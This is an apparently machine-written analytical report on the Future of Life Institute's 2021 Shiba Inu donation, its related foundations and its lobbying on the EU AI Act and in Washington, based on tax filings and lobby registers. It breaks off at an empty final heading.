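# Scrutiny of the Future of Life Institute's lobbying and funding, 2022 to 2024

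## The institute, the 2021 donation and where the money went

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, mainly artificial intelligence but also biotechnology and nuclear weapons. Five people founded it in March 2014: the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark, who is its president; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and now FLI's executive director; the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a Tufts University researcher who is married to Max Tegmark. All five sat on the board in 2024. FLI makes grants, holds conferences and publishes open letters. Its best-known letter, in March 2023, called for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. FLI also lobbies lawmakers in Brussels and Washington.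 Between 2022 and 2024, journalists and critics scrutinized that lobbying and the enormous cryptocurrency gift behind FLI's growth.

Elon Musk funded FLI's first research programme with a $10 million donation in 2015. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a page that collects the institute's tax filings, shows annual revenue of between $2.1 million and $3.3 million from 2015 to 2019, so FLI cannot have recorded the whole donation in a single year. In 2020 revenue was $482,479 and spending was $468,809. The return for that year lists no salaries. FLI ended 2020 with $2.4 million, and its revenue in 2021 was more than a thousand times larger than in 2020.

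### Returns, endowments and lobbying

Much of what outsiders know about this money comes from Form 990, the annual return that most US tax-exempt organisations must file with the tax authority. It covers income, spending, assets, pay and grants, but the public version leaves out donors' names.

An endowment is money that an organisation keeps invested to pay for its work over many years. In strict accounting usage, the donor must have imposed that restriction. If a board merely decides to treat money that way, accountants call it funds functioning as an endowment. An apparent gap of $21 million on FLI's website depends on this distinction.

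US tax law defines lobbying as attempts to influence specific legislation, either by approaching lawmakers and their staff or by urging the public to do so, and a charity may do only a limited amount of it. Open letters, films, research and general argument about AI risk count as advocacy, even when everyone involved hopes they will lead to changes in the law. FLI's 2024 return, in the copy on the filings database Siviq, lists $277,827 for outside lobbyists' fees and, separately, $1.86 million for advertising. The law firm Dentons alone received $439,130 for "strategic and lobbying consulting", so FLI presumably booked at least $161,000 of that as something other than lobbying. This is not improper, but it means that the lobbying figure on a tax return covers only one legally defined activity and can be far smaller than the amount an organisation spends on trying to change policy.

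Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute*, another extract from the filings, shows zero lobbying fees on the 2021 return and a $120,000 grant to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, for "advocacy around the EU AI Act". The lobbying registers in Brussels and Washington use their own definitions of lobbying.

### The Shiba Inu gift

Shiba Inu (SHIB) is a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token whose price rests largely on internet enthusiasm. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, came to hold a vast amount of it because SHIB's creators sent him half of the supply to promote the coin. He described what happened next in a long post on X in 2026, which CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* summarises. The tokens' paper value shot past $1 billion. Buterin thought the bubble would soon burst, so he hurried to swap some of the SHIB for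 ether, Ethereum's own currency, and gave the proceeds to several causes. He then split the remaining SHIB in two. One half went to CryptoRelief, a medical relief effort for India, and the other to FLI, whose plans at the time covered biosafety, nuclear weapons and AI. (He has since criticised its turn to political campaigning.)

Buterin said he did not expect FLI to get anything near the paper value of the SHIB because the token was thinly traded. Paper value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, and that price may reflect only a handful of small trades. Someone selling a huge holding soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept lower offers, so in a thin market the price can collapse long before the sale is finished. FLI in fact cashed out about $500 million, according to CryptoPotato.

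The tax return fits that figure fairly well. FLI booked non-cash gifts of $665,882,523 in 2021, according to Intellispect's extract. The return does not name the giver, but an earlier version of FLI's funding page, *Finances*, describes a "large and unconditional donation" from Buterin in 2021 and calls him "our largest donor by far". The $665 million that press reports usually quote is a valuation, because FLI records gifts at fair value when it receives them, and they may sell for a different amount. FLI also recorded a $123.6 million loss on asset sales that year. If all of that loss came from selling SHIB, the gift brought in about $542 million, less than a fifth below its book value. The return does not separate SHIB from other assets, so this is only a rough check.

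### The accounts from 2020 to 2024

The figures below come from ProPublica's extracts of the five returns, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Contributions | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 670.5 | 549.5 | 16.1 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 0.02 | −85.6 | 379.0 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 21.1 | 21.3 | 17.4 | 5.1 |

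FLI's 2021 revenue was lower than its contributions because Form 990 subtracts losses on sales. Contributions of $670.5 million plus $2.6 million in investment income, less the $123.6 million loss, came to $549.5 million. About $4.6 million of the contributions was cash, and the rest, more than 99%, was non-cash. FLI spent little of it at first. Its 2021 grants were $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation for "improved truth-finding tools", and the $120,000 to The Future Society. At the end of the year, FLI held $335.0 million in securities that were either not publicly traded or listed separately from public ones on the return, $123.9 million in unspecified "other assets", and $78.0 million in cash and savings.

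The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had revenue of minus $85.6 million in 2022 because its $90.0 million loss on sales of assets far exceeded its $4.4 million in interest and dividends and $21,898 in gifts. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position*, published through the German parliament's lobby register, puts the full investment loss at $150.8 million. That is about $60.8 million more because it includes the fall in value of investments that FLI had not sold. Neither figure is broken down by type of asset, though FLI's remaining digital assets were worth only $28,400 by the end of 2022.

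Most of the fall from $537.1 million to $11.6 million came from grants, which totalled $372.7 million. FLI's other programmes and its administration cost $6.3 million, bringing total expenses to $379.0 million. Investment losses of $150.8 million explain a little under 30% of the drop, and $4.4 million in income offset a small part of it. The balance sheet alone does not show that most of the money went to other organisations, several of which FLI's own directors run.

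### Who received the 2022 grants

Schedule I of a Form 990 lists grants to recipients in the United States by name. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a grant-search service, reproduces the entries but dates almost all of them 2025, which is wrong. The two biggest recipients' own first returns, for 2022, show receipts of exactly the sums in question. For the smaller entries, Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* counts five grants in 2022 and four in 2023, and its year-on-year percentages leave only one way to sort them. On that reconstruction, FLI's 2022 grants look like this:

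| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | $162,587,667 |
| Future of Life Foundation | $25,025,000 |
| Improve the News Foundation | $2,950,000 |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | $1,113,685 |
| Good Ventures Foundation | $161,865 |
| No named recipient | about $180.9 million |
| Total | $372,709,520 |

The first three are related organisations, meaning they share control with FLI, and they received more than 99% of the money that went to named US recipients.

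FLI's directors set up the Future of Life Foundation in 2022 to develop and support institutions that share FLI's aims. The foundation's directors were Tegmark, Aguirre, Tallinn and Chita-Tegmark. Its first return, also on Siviq, shows that it received the $25,025,000 and had spent nothing by December.

The same four people made up the entire board of the Lightcone Foundation, which also dates from 2022 and has its address in Sparks, Nevada. According to its first return, on Siviq, all $162.6 million of its contributions came from related organisations. About $112.6 million arrived as publicly traded securities, so FLI transferred much of its portfolio without selling it first. Lightcone had no employees. It made one grant that year, of $10 million, to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity in which the donor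 permanently gives up the money but can still recommend where it goes. The charity's tax return lists the grants it pays out without linking them to particular accounts, so outsiders usually can't trace the money further. FLI's own $10 million grant to the same foundation in 2021 has an almost identical description, "charitable work in support of FLI's mission", but the entry doesn't confirm that the grant also set up a donor-advised fund. Lightcone ended 2022 with $147.7 million.

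Lightcone is formally a supporting organisation, a type of charity that exists to support another one, in this case the Future of Life Foundation. FLI has the same status, even though it is eight years older than the foundation and gave it its starting money. The filings include no explanation, but tax status is a plausible reason. A charity that gets nearly all its money from a single donor risks being classified as a private foundation, and US tax rules penalise lobbying by private foundations so heavily that they effectively ban it. Supporting organisations avoid that classification, and the notes to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 confirm that FLI does.

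No filing links Lightcone to the Buterin donation by name, but the $162.6 million that FLI granted it in 2022 almost certainly came from that donation. FLI began 2021 with $2.4 million, received $4.6 million in cash gifts that year and almost nothing the next, and earned about $7 million in interest and dividends over the two years. The grant can therefore only have come from the 2021 non-cash gifts and whatever FLI bought with the proceeds. The link is weaker for what Lightcone owns today. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* puts its assets at $174.4 million, more than it had at the end of 2022, even though it has since made some $46 million in grants. FLI gave it a further $6.5 million (in 2023, by the same reconstruction), but that covers only a small part of the difference. Investment gains or new donors must have supplied the rest.

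That leaves $180.9 million, nearly half of the year's grants, with no named recipient. The most likely explanation is that the money went abroad. Kindora and Grantable list only recipients in the United States, and Form 990 reports foreign grants by world region without naming the recipients. Lightcone's return also lists a seventh related organization, Future of Life Institute Europe, with an address in Geneva and "grantmaking" as its activity. A large transfer to Geneva would fit the numbers, but neither FLI's accounts nor the grant lists record one. Confirming it or ruling it out would require the foreign schedule of FLI's 2022 return or the Geneva organization's own accounts.

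FLI's *2022 Grants* presents "some of the institutional grants" from that year and gives no amounts. It lists the Foresight Institute, an AI policy programme at Berkeley, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a University of Southern California programme that advises screenwriters, and the conservation project Wise Ancestors. It does not list the transfers to Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation. Three of the American grantees on the page are missing from the Schedule I entries for 2022. FLI may have paid them through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, as it did for several projects in 2024.

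### Why the website shows $85,000

On its finances page for 2024, the Future of Life Institute reported $85,000 in income "from individual and new donors", but its Form 990 for the same year shows contributions of $21,136,620.

The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 resolve the discrepancy. They show that $21,050,000 of that year's contributions came as investments, and Kindora lists a Lightcone grant to FLI for exactly that amount. The remaining contributions total $86,620, which the website, whose figures were approximate and unaudited, evidently rounded to $85,000. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, likewise shows that Lightcone gave about €20.2 million of the roughly €20.3 million donated to FLI in 2024.

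In 2023, FLI received $4,874,714 in contributions. Of this, $4,250,000 arrived as investments and again matches an entry in Lightcone's grant list, so the same subtraction leaves exactly $624,714 from other donors. In that transitional year, FLI spent $16.3 million, mostly by drawing down what was left of its own portfolio, and finished with net assets of $1.2 million, less than a month's spending. By the reconstruction above, it also sent Lightcone more than it got back.

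The $85,000 figure was accurate for the category FLI chose to report. In the next sentence on the page, however, FLI wrote that the gap between income and spending "was covered out of our endowment". FLI had no endowment of its own that could have covered $17 million, and it reported on its 2024 return that it held none. The money came as a grant from Lightcone, a separate legal entity that the page did not mention. "Our endowment" is a fair description of how the arrangement works, since four of FLI's five directors made up Lightcone's whole board in its first year, but it doesn't tell readers which organisation paid.

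FLI has since changed the wording. The current version of FLI's *Finances* attributes the 2025 shortfall to "funds functioning as an endowment", which is closer to accounting usage, but it still doesn't name Lightcone. The sums have also grown. According to the 2025 audit, included in FLI's filing with the German register, grants from Lightcone made up $45,197,838 of the $45,234,659 in total contributions, with the other $36,821 coming from everyone else.

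## Lobbying in Brussels

FLI reported spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, a little under 3% of its total spending that year. In Brussels, it lobbied mainly on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. However, FLI's entry on LobbyFacts, the main independent database of EU lobbyists, shows "none declared" instead of a spending figure.

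### What the EU register requires

The EU Transparency Register is a public list of organisations that try to influence EU laws, policies or decisions. Registration is formally voluntary, but according to the register's *Guidelines*, lobbyists need an entry before they can meet a commissioner or a member of a commissioner's private office, get a long-term pass to the European Parliament or speak at its committee hearings. The register defines lobbying more broadly than US tax law does. Position papers, open letters, campaigns and commissioned research all count if they aim to influence EU policy, so a lobbying figure from the register can include work that FLI would not report as lobbying on its Form 990.

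The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) sets different financial disclosure rules for registrants depending on the kind of interest they represent. A company or trade association must estimate its yearly lobbying costs within a bracket, such as €10,000 to €24,999. A consultancy must declare its revenue from each client, also in brackets. An organisation that represents no commercial interests must give its total budget and main types of funding, and name any contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that budget. Registrants choose their own category, but the register's staff can ask them to justify what they enter.

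Until 20 September 2021, non-commercial organisations also had to give a lobbying budget. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, run LobbyFacts, a database that copies the official data and keeps old versions. They want the requirement restored because a reader can't compare one organisation's total budget with another's lobbying costs. Their complaint about spending seems clearly right. The newer rule on donors, however, is stricter than the American one, because it requires FLI to name the Lightcone Foundation publicly.

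### FLI's entry

FLI registered on 24 June 2021 under the number 787064543128-10, a week before the new agreement took effect. The timing explains the figure of €17,500 for its 2020 costs. FLI almost certainly never reported that exact amount. It is the midpoint of the €10,000 to €24,999 bracket, used because a database needs a single number to chart spending over time. The figure shows only that FLI's declared costs fell within that range, in a year when it had no staff in Europe.

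For later years FLI has counted as non-commercial, and it left the cost field blank, as the rules allow. It volunteered the €446,619 figure in a free-text field for complementary information. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*, an automated fact-check from March 2026, quotes FLI as saying that the sum includes staff salaries and "our spending on Dentons Global Advisors", a consultancy. The fact-check's headline gives the sum in dollars instead of euros. LobbyFacts shows "none declared" because it can't rank a figure given in the free-text field.

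The number is hard to reconcile with FLI's tax return, which shows $439,130 (roughly €406,000) going to Dentons. If all of that had been spent on Brussels, only about €40,000 would have been left to pay six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time staff. Most of the Dentons money presumably paid for work elsewhere, unless the two documents refer to different Dentons companies. The consultancy's own register entry could help check this, since consultancies must report what each client paid them, at least to the nearest bracket.

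The staff numbers are estimates too. Registrants assign each person 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a full-time job, and the register adds these up. Longterm Wiki had earlier recorded five lobbyists, 2.5 full-time equivalents and three Parliament passes for FLI. At the time of its check, the figures were six lobbyists, 3.25 full-time equivalents and no passes. The older figures are undated and may come from an earlier version of the entry.

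LobbyFacts also counts seven high-level Commission meetings for FLI. This is a running total, and until 2025 it covered only meetings with commissioners, their private offices and directors-general, so it left out meetings with the lower-ranking officials who drafted the legislation. It also excludes meetings with national governments, where the AI Act faced the most opposition in late 2023.

Any spending figures that FLI volunteered for 2022 and 2023 would be in older versions of the entry, which the EU keeps on its open data portal. FLI's team was smaller then. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session from January 2022, FLI described two EU staff, both hired in 2021, and it had three people in Brussels by November 2022. Its spending was therefore probably lower too, but headcount doesn't show consultancy fees, which can change a great deal from year to year.

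FLI also appears in the German parliament's register, where its entry for July 2023 is labelled "Angaben teilweise verweigert" (information partly withheld). Lobbyregister shows that the missing item was FLI's annual accounts for 2022. FLI said its auditors had not finished them and referred readers to its website and its EU entry. It did disclose lobbying costs of €20,001 to €30,000 for that year, and it later attached audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. For 2024, FLI declared lobbying costs of €40,001 to €50,000 and 0.08 of a full-time job, or about one month's work for one person. For 2025, Lobbyregister lists €0 and no staff time, although the same entry names three people who lobby for FLI and says that it also uses outside contractors. A separate filing with the German Bundestag (2025) describes one contractor arranging meetings for FLI with members of parliament and ministry staff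 about autonomous weapons. That is difficult to reconcile with spending of €0, unless the contractor worked for free or FLI booked the cost elsewhere.

### The grant to The Future Society

FLI's €446,619 covers its own staff and consultants. It excludes grants to other organisations that lobby on the same law. FLI made at least two such grants to The Future Society, starting with the $120,000 in 2021.

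LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) lists a €365,000 contribution from FLI in 2023, about 18% of the organisation's €1,990,992 budget. The Future Society declared four lobbyists, equivalent to two full-time staff, and named the AI Act among its lobbying targets. The page lists seven high-level Commission meetings, but two have the same date, official and subject, so the real number is probably six. Five of those concerned the AI Act, and three of them took place in the nine weeks before negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023.

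FLI's grant of €365,000 helped to sustain a second organisation that was talking to the Commission about the same law, and someone who read only FLI's entry would not learn of it. The grant does not make The Future Society a front for FLI. Its largest funder that year, DALHAP Investments, gave €750,000, more than twice as much as FLI, and The Future Society states that it represents only its own interests. Its entry does not tie FLI's grant to lobbying, and some of the money may have paid for research or for work outside Europe.

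Another €377,000 came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the charity where both FLI and Lightcone had placed $10 million. The entry names only the foundation, so there is no evidence that the money originated with FLI. If it did, FLI's share of The Future Society's budget would rise to about 37%.

Under the 10% rule, smaller grants do not appear, so a contribution of €365,000 to an organisation with a budget of €4 million would not have been listed.

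### FLI's spending next to the industry's

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €113 million in 2023, about 250 times FLI's figure for 2024. Counting the whole grant to The Future Society as FLI lobbying lowers the ratio to about 140 to 1, but this understates the gap because not all of the grant was spent on lobbying.

Neither ratio describes lobbying on the AI Act very well. The €113 million covers hundreds of companies and associations and all the digital laws they lobbied on, from competition to privacy, while FLI worked mainly on AI. The figures also cover different years, and the industry total is based on spending brackets that companies report themselves. A comparison of what each side spent on the AI Act would be more useful, but the register doesn't split costs by law.

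Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that industry accounted for 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 and 66% of those held by members of the European Parliament. The Parliament's figure had been 56% between 2019 and 2022. FLI, The Future Society and all other non-industry groups shared the remaining meetings. These figures support the view that FLI did a small share of the lobbying, but they are weak evidence of how persuasive it was, since a short meeting with the right negotiator can matter more than dozens of others.

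### What FLI wanted from the AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. It banned a few practices and put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, fitted this scheme badly. The developer of such a model doesn't know everything it will be used for, and a small company that builds a recruitment tool on it can't inspect how the developer trained the model.

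FLI wanted the law to place duties on the developers themselves. The German Bundestag's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), which FLI filed with the German register, lists regulating general-purpose models as FLI's aim for the Act. FLI's *Protect the EU AI Act* argues that "controls begin upstream, not downstream", and that voluntary codes are a weak substitute for binding rules.

By late 2022 EU governments had moved some way towards this, proposing to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but leaving the hard questions for the Commission to settle later (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Byte by byte*, 2023). The Parliament then decided to regulate foundation models, the large models on which many products are built. France and Germany resisted in the final negotiations, which Fortune (2023) linked to their domestic companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.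 Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral who had been France's digital minister until the year before, led its lobbying, and Tegmark attacked him on X for working on his former portfolio.

FLI's case against the French and German position was partly economic. In *FLI Position Paper* (2023), Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, both members of FLI's EU policy team, argued that computing power, data and talent, not regulation, would decide the fate of AI development in Europe. FLI also ran a public campaign, which its *Save the EU AI Act* announced to more than 41,000 newsletter subscribers. It signed a joint letter, published by the campaign group Avaaz, that urged negotiators not to accept voluntary codes as sufficient for general-purpose models. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that mainly works to expose lobbyists, signed the same letter.

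The final law gave FLI much of what it had asked for. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

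Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, notes that the US executive order on AI set a threshold ten times higher, so the European one covers smaller models. The centre also warns that unclear rules and too few enforcement staff could make the Act ineffective.

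FLI did not get everything it wanted from the Act, which lets developers carry out the required tests themselves. FLI kept pressing for outside testers after the Act became law. In the German Bundestag's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex* (2025), FLI asked that the code of practice, which spells out how developers can meet their duties, require testing by qualified and independent third parties.

### How much of this was FLI's doing

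The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) calls the EU AI Act a milestone "that we helped shape", and the institute's staff page *Risto Uuk* credits Uuk with contributing to the provisions on general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Both claims are plausible but vague enough that almost any active participant could make them.

The best-known outside account is an article that Politico Europe published in November 2022. According to the summary by the Armenian news site NEWS.am, the article reported that FLI had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act over the previous year, and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side of its arguments. The article said most people agreed that FLI had been effective, although some worried that it distracted from more pressing harms.

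Politico's named source was Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, a centre-right member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act. Zenner called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical knowledge, but found them sometimes too worried about technology. His testimony is useful because he dealt with them and had no obvious reason to flatter them. His description suggests they were good lobbyists, but in the quoted remarks he doesn't credit FLI with a particular change to the Act's text. The broader judgement that FLI was effective is Politico's own.

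The article's most specific example concerned manipulation. The Commission had proposed a ban on AI that manipulates people by "subliminal" means. Brakel thought the word left loopholes, and FLI asked for a change. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members of parliament leading work on the Act, was also pushing for a broader ban. The final Article 5 also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", though only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. FLI's lobbying may have led to this change, but Tudorache could also have reached the same view independently or heard it from somebody else. Evidence that could settle the question would include drafts that borrowed FLI's wording, or a negotiator's account of where the amendment came from.

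ChatGPT is an obvious rival explanation in the case of general-purpose AI. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, a week before EU governments finalised their position. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's main drafter at the Commission, has since blamed the timing for "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". ChatGPT made general-purpose AI famous overnight, so it probably mattered more than a team of three.

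ChatGPT's release can't explain everything, however. A week is very little time for 27 governments to devise and agree on new rules, so the general-purpose clauses in their text were almost certainly under discussion before the release. FLI had been working on the Act since 2021, so it was in a position to help get the subject onto the agenda early. That is a smaller achievement than writing the final rules, but perhaps a more credible one to attribute to FLI.

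FLI may have had its largest effect outside meetings. Silicon Continent lists FLI's pause letter as part of the alarm that surrounded the negotiations. FLI also runs one of the main reference websites on the AI Act, as it discloses in *About us*, and Uuk's newsletter about the law has more than 50,000 subscribers. Officials and journalists who used these got their basic information about the Act from one of the organisations lobbying on it. Counts of meetings or lobbyists do not measure that kind of influence. FLI did not hide the connection, since it puts its EU register number on the website.

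## Lobbying in Washington

FLI spent $17.4 million in 2024. Its tax return for that year lists $277,827 in lobbying fees, or 1.6% of the total. It paid Dentons, its lobbying firm in Washington, $439,130, or 2.5%. Neither figure includes spending on FLI's own staff, and both may include work outside Washington.

### What a quarterly report contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) requires a lobbying firm to file a quarterly report for each client, stating its income from that client. An organisation that employs its own lobbyists files for itself and reports its lobbying expenses. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least 20% of their working time for a client on lobbying over three months. Both amounts are good-faith estimates, which filers are supposed to round to the nearest $10,000.

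A typical example is the report that Dentons filed for the satellite company Astranis (U.S. Senate, 2026). It lists $105,000 in income, an issue code for aerospace, two defence bills, three lobbyists, and the House and Senate as the bodies they lobbied. It doesn't list which members or staff they met or what they asked for. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) notes that firms also don't have to divide their income between issues.

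The LDA covers direct contact with federal officials and the work that supports it. It generally doesn't cover advertising aimed at the public, published research, grants to other groups or lobbying of state legislatures. In September 2024, the Washington television station WJLA added FLI documents to the FCC's *Political Files*, where broadcasters keep records of political and issue advertising. The cost of such advertising doesn't appear in LDA reports, even if members of Congress see it.

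Lobbying reports can also omit staff pay. A lobbying firm reports what a client pays the firm, so the client's own policy staff appear only if the client registers separately. Congress.wiki, a website that compiles lobbying filings, lists Dentons as FLI's only registrant. FLI's director of US policy, Landon Klein, earned $186,436 in 2024, according to ProPublica, and Dentons' reports would not include any of that pay. FLI could lawfully leave it unreported if Klein spent less than a fifth of the working week on lobbying.

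### From science budgets to AI policy

FLI's first lobbyists in Washington worked largely on science funding. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* names three people for this work, Tony Samp, Nathaniel Bell and Liz Albertine, but not their firm. The firm was almost certainly DLA Piper, an international law firm. Samp leads its AI policy practice in Washington, and the press mentions on its web page *Tony Samp* suggest he was already at the firm in April 2020.

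The oldest of the eight bills is a spending package that became law in December 2020, and the newest is a science funding bill that reached the Senate in July 2023. DLA Piper therefore probably worked for FLI from late 2020 or 2021 until at least the summer of 2023. If the firm started in 2020, FLI was paying federal lobbyists before it received the SHIB donation.

Four of the bills were annual spending bills for commerce, justice and science. These fund the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for AI. Another bill, titled the "Supreme Court Security Funding Act of 2022", became the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American chip factories and authorised more research spending. Two others on the list were earlier versions of the same package.

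FLI's choice of lobbyists fits this agenda. Albertine had been chief of staff to Rosa DeLauro, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee in 2021 and 2022. Samp had advised Senator Martin Heinrich, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, and was the main author of Heinrich's $2.2 billion AI research bill. FLI was probably seeking funding for research and standards, although the record doesn't include its position on any of the bills.

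DLA Piper also represented OpenAI. The firm's page on Samp cites a September 2023 Politico article headlined "The law firm acting as OpenAI's sherpa in Washington". FLI's pause letter had come out six months earlier. FLI hired another firm at about this time. A conflict of interest would be an obvious reason, but FLI could also have wanted different lobbyists, and LDA reports don't require clients to explain such changes.

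The second firm was Dentons. Another page of ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists Matthew Cutts, Callie Fuselier, Jordan Cooper and Patrick Kirby as lobbyists for this engagement. This page also names no firm, but Congress.wiki places Cutts and Fuselier at Dentons, and Cooper is one of the lobbyists on the Astranis report. In June 2024, the ProPublica page showed a registration followed by reports for a third, a fourth and a first quarter, without giving years, so Dentons most likely started by the third quarter of 2023.

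The registration describes the work as "advocacy related to artificial intelligence policy issues", and ProPublica lists no bills under it. These records therefore give less detail about FLI's lobbying after mid-2023, when AI had become a major issue in Congress, than about its earlier lobbying on science budgets.

FLI's publications partly fill that gap. In May 2024, four senators, including Heinrich, published a roadmap for AI legislation. A month later, FLI's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) recommended ways to put it into practice. The paper covers testing of advanced general-purpose AI, legal liability, export controls, autonomous weapons, open-source models and deepfakes. Dentons may have raised all of these issues with Congress or only a few.

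### The sums by year

| Year | Firm in Washington | Lobbying amount | FLI's marketing | FLI's total expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | probably DLA Piper | $0 (tax return) | $209,782 | $16.1 million |
| 2022 | DLA Piper | – | – | $379.0 million |
| 2023 | DLA Piper, then Dentons | – | $960,938 | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | Dentons | $277,827 (tax return) | $1,861,938 | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | Dentons | about $360,000 (LDA) | $5,794,889 | $46.2 million |

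A dash means that neither ProPublica's pages nor FLI's published accounts give a separate figure. The sums for 2022 and 2023 are in the firms' quarterly reports to Congress. The 2024 and 2025 lobbying amounts come from different kinds of document, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of growth.

The 2025 figure is an estimate based on Congress.wiki data, which shows about $450,000 over five quarterly reports up to March 2026. That averages $90,000 a quarter, or $360,000 a year, which is 0.8% of FLI's 2025 expenses.

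The zero for 2021 is odd, because DLA Piper's work for FLI had probably begun by then. FLI may have booked the payments under "other" fees for services, which came to $1,469,059 according to Intellispect. DLA Piper may instead have started only in early 2022 and cited the 2020 law as background, but that seems less likely.

FLI's marketing spending grew much faster than any of the lobbying figures, reaching almost 28 times its 2021 level by 2025. Some of it presumably promoted podcasts, contests and other work not aimed at any bill. Even so, LDA reports do not show most of the growth in FLI's efforts to influence opinion.

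### How much a charity may lobby

By default, US tax law bars charities from making lobbying a "substantial part" of their activities. Congress never defined the phrase. A federal appeals court ruled in 1955 that lobbying was not substantial when it took up less than 5% of an organisation's time and effort, but later courts declined to adopt a fixed percentage.

Since 1976, most charities have been able to opt for a spending test instead, known as the 501(h) election after its section of the tax code. Supporting organisations such as FLI generally qualify. The test allows a charity to spend 20% of its first $500,000 of charitable spending on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a cap of $1 million. If nearly all of FLI's $17.4 million in 2024 counted as charitable spending, the calculation would be:

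$$\$100{,}000 + \$75{,}000 + \$50{,}000 + 0.05 \times \$15.9\text{ million} = \$1.02\text{ million}$$

The cap would reduce that to $1 million. It takes effect at $17 million of charitable spending, so FLI had only just reached it. FLI's expenses rose to $46.2 million the following year, but its allowance would have stayed the same. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if its lobbying spending is more than 50% over the limit across a four-year period.

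FLI was probably within the overall limit in 2024. Its payments to Dentons, plus the full pay and benefits of Klein and of Mark Brakel, its director of policy, came to $845,545. That total excludes more junior policy staff, including those in Brussels, whose work can count because the tax authority treats foreign laws as legislation too. But it also counts all of the work by Dentons and both directors as lobbying, which is surely an overestimate.

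The test sets a lower limit for grassroots lobbying, which usually means urging the public to contact lawmakers about a specific bill. FLI could spend only $250,000 on it, a quarter of its total allowance. It would have exceeded that limit if more than about 13% of its 2024 marketing spending had gone to such appeals. Advertisements that warn about AI in general don't normally count, so FLI's compliance depends more on what its advertisements said than on how much they cost.

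Charities report lobbying on Schedule C of Form 990. They must attach it if they "engage in lobbying activities, or have a section 501(h) election in effect", according to the form's checklist, reproduced in GuideStar's *Form 990*, a copy of another organisation's return. Part II-A is for charities that chose the spending test, and Part II-B is for those that didn't. Neither ProPublica's summary figures nor FLI's audited accounts include the schedule, so they don't show which test applied to FLI or what total it declared. The 2024 audit has no line for lobbying, and the fees are presumably part of the $2,032,368 that FLI spent on legal and professional services.

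The Schedule C total would probably differ from the LDA total even if both were accurate. Schedule C should include staff pay, grassroots appeals and lobbying on state or foreign laws, which Dentons' federal reports leave out. It should also include grants that FLI earmarked for lobbying, which might include part of the $120,000 it gave The Future Society for advocacy on the EU AI Act. The LDA, however, covers some contacts with federal agencies about regulations that tax law generally doesn't treat as lobbying.

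FLI couldn't easily avoid the cap by lobbying through its sister charities. Under the spending test, charities share a single limit if their boards overlap enough for one to control another's lobbying, and in 2022 FLI's board overlapped heavily with those of Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation. A social welfare organisation, a different type of nonprofit whose donors get no tax deduction, can lobby without this cap. FLI's 2025 audit lists a related nonprofit called Future of Life Action and Research. Its name would suit a lobbying arm, but the audit doesn't give the nonprofit's tax status and shows only one transaction between it and FLI, a debt of $2,883.

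### Next to the companies

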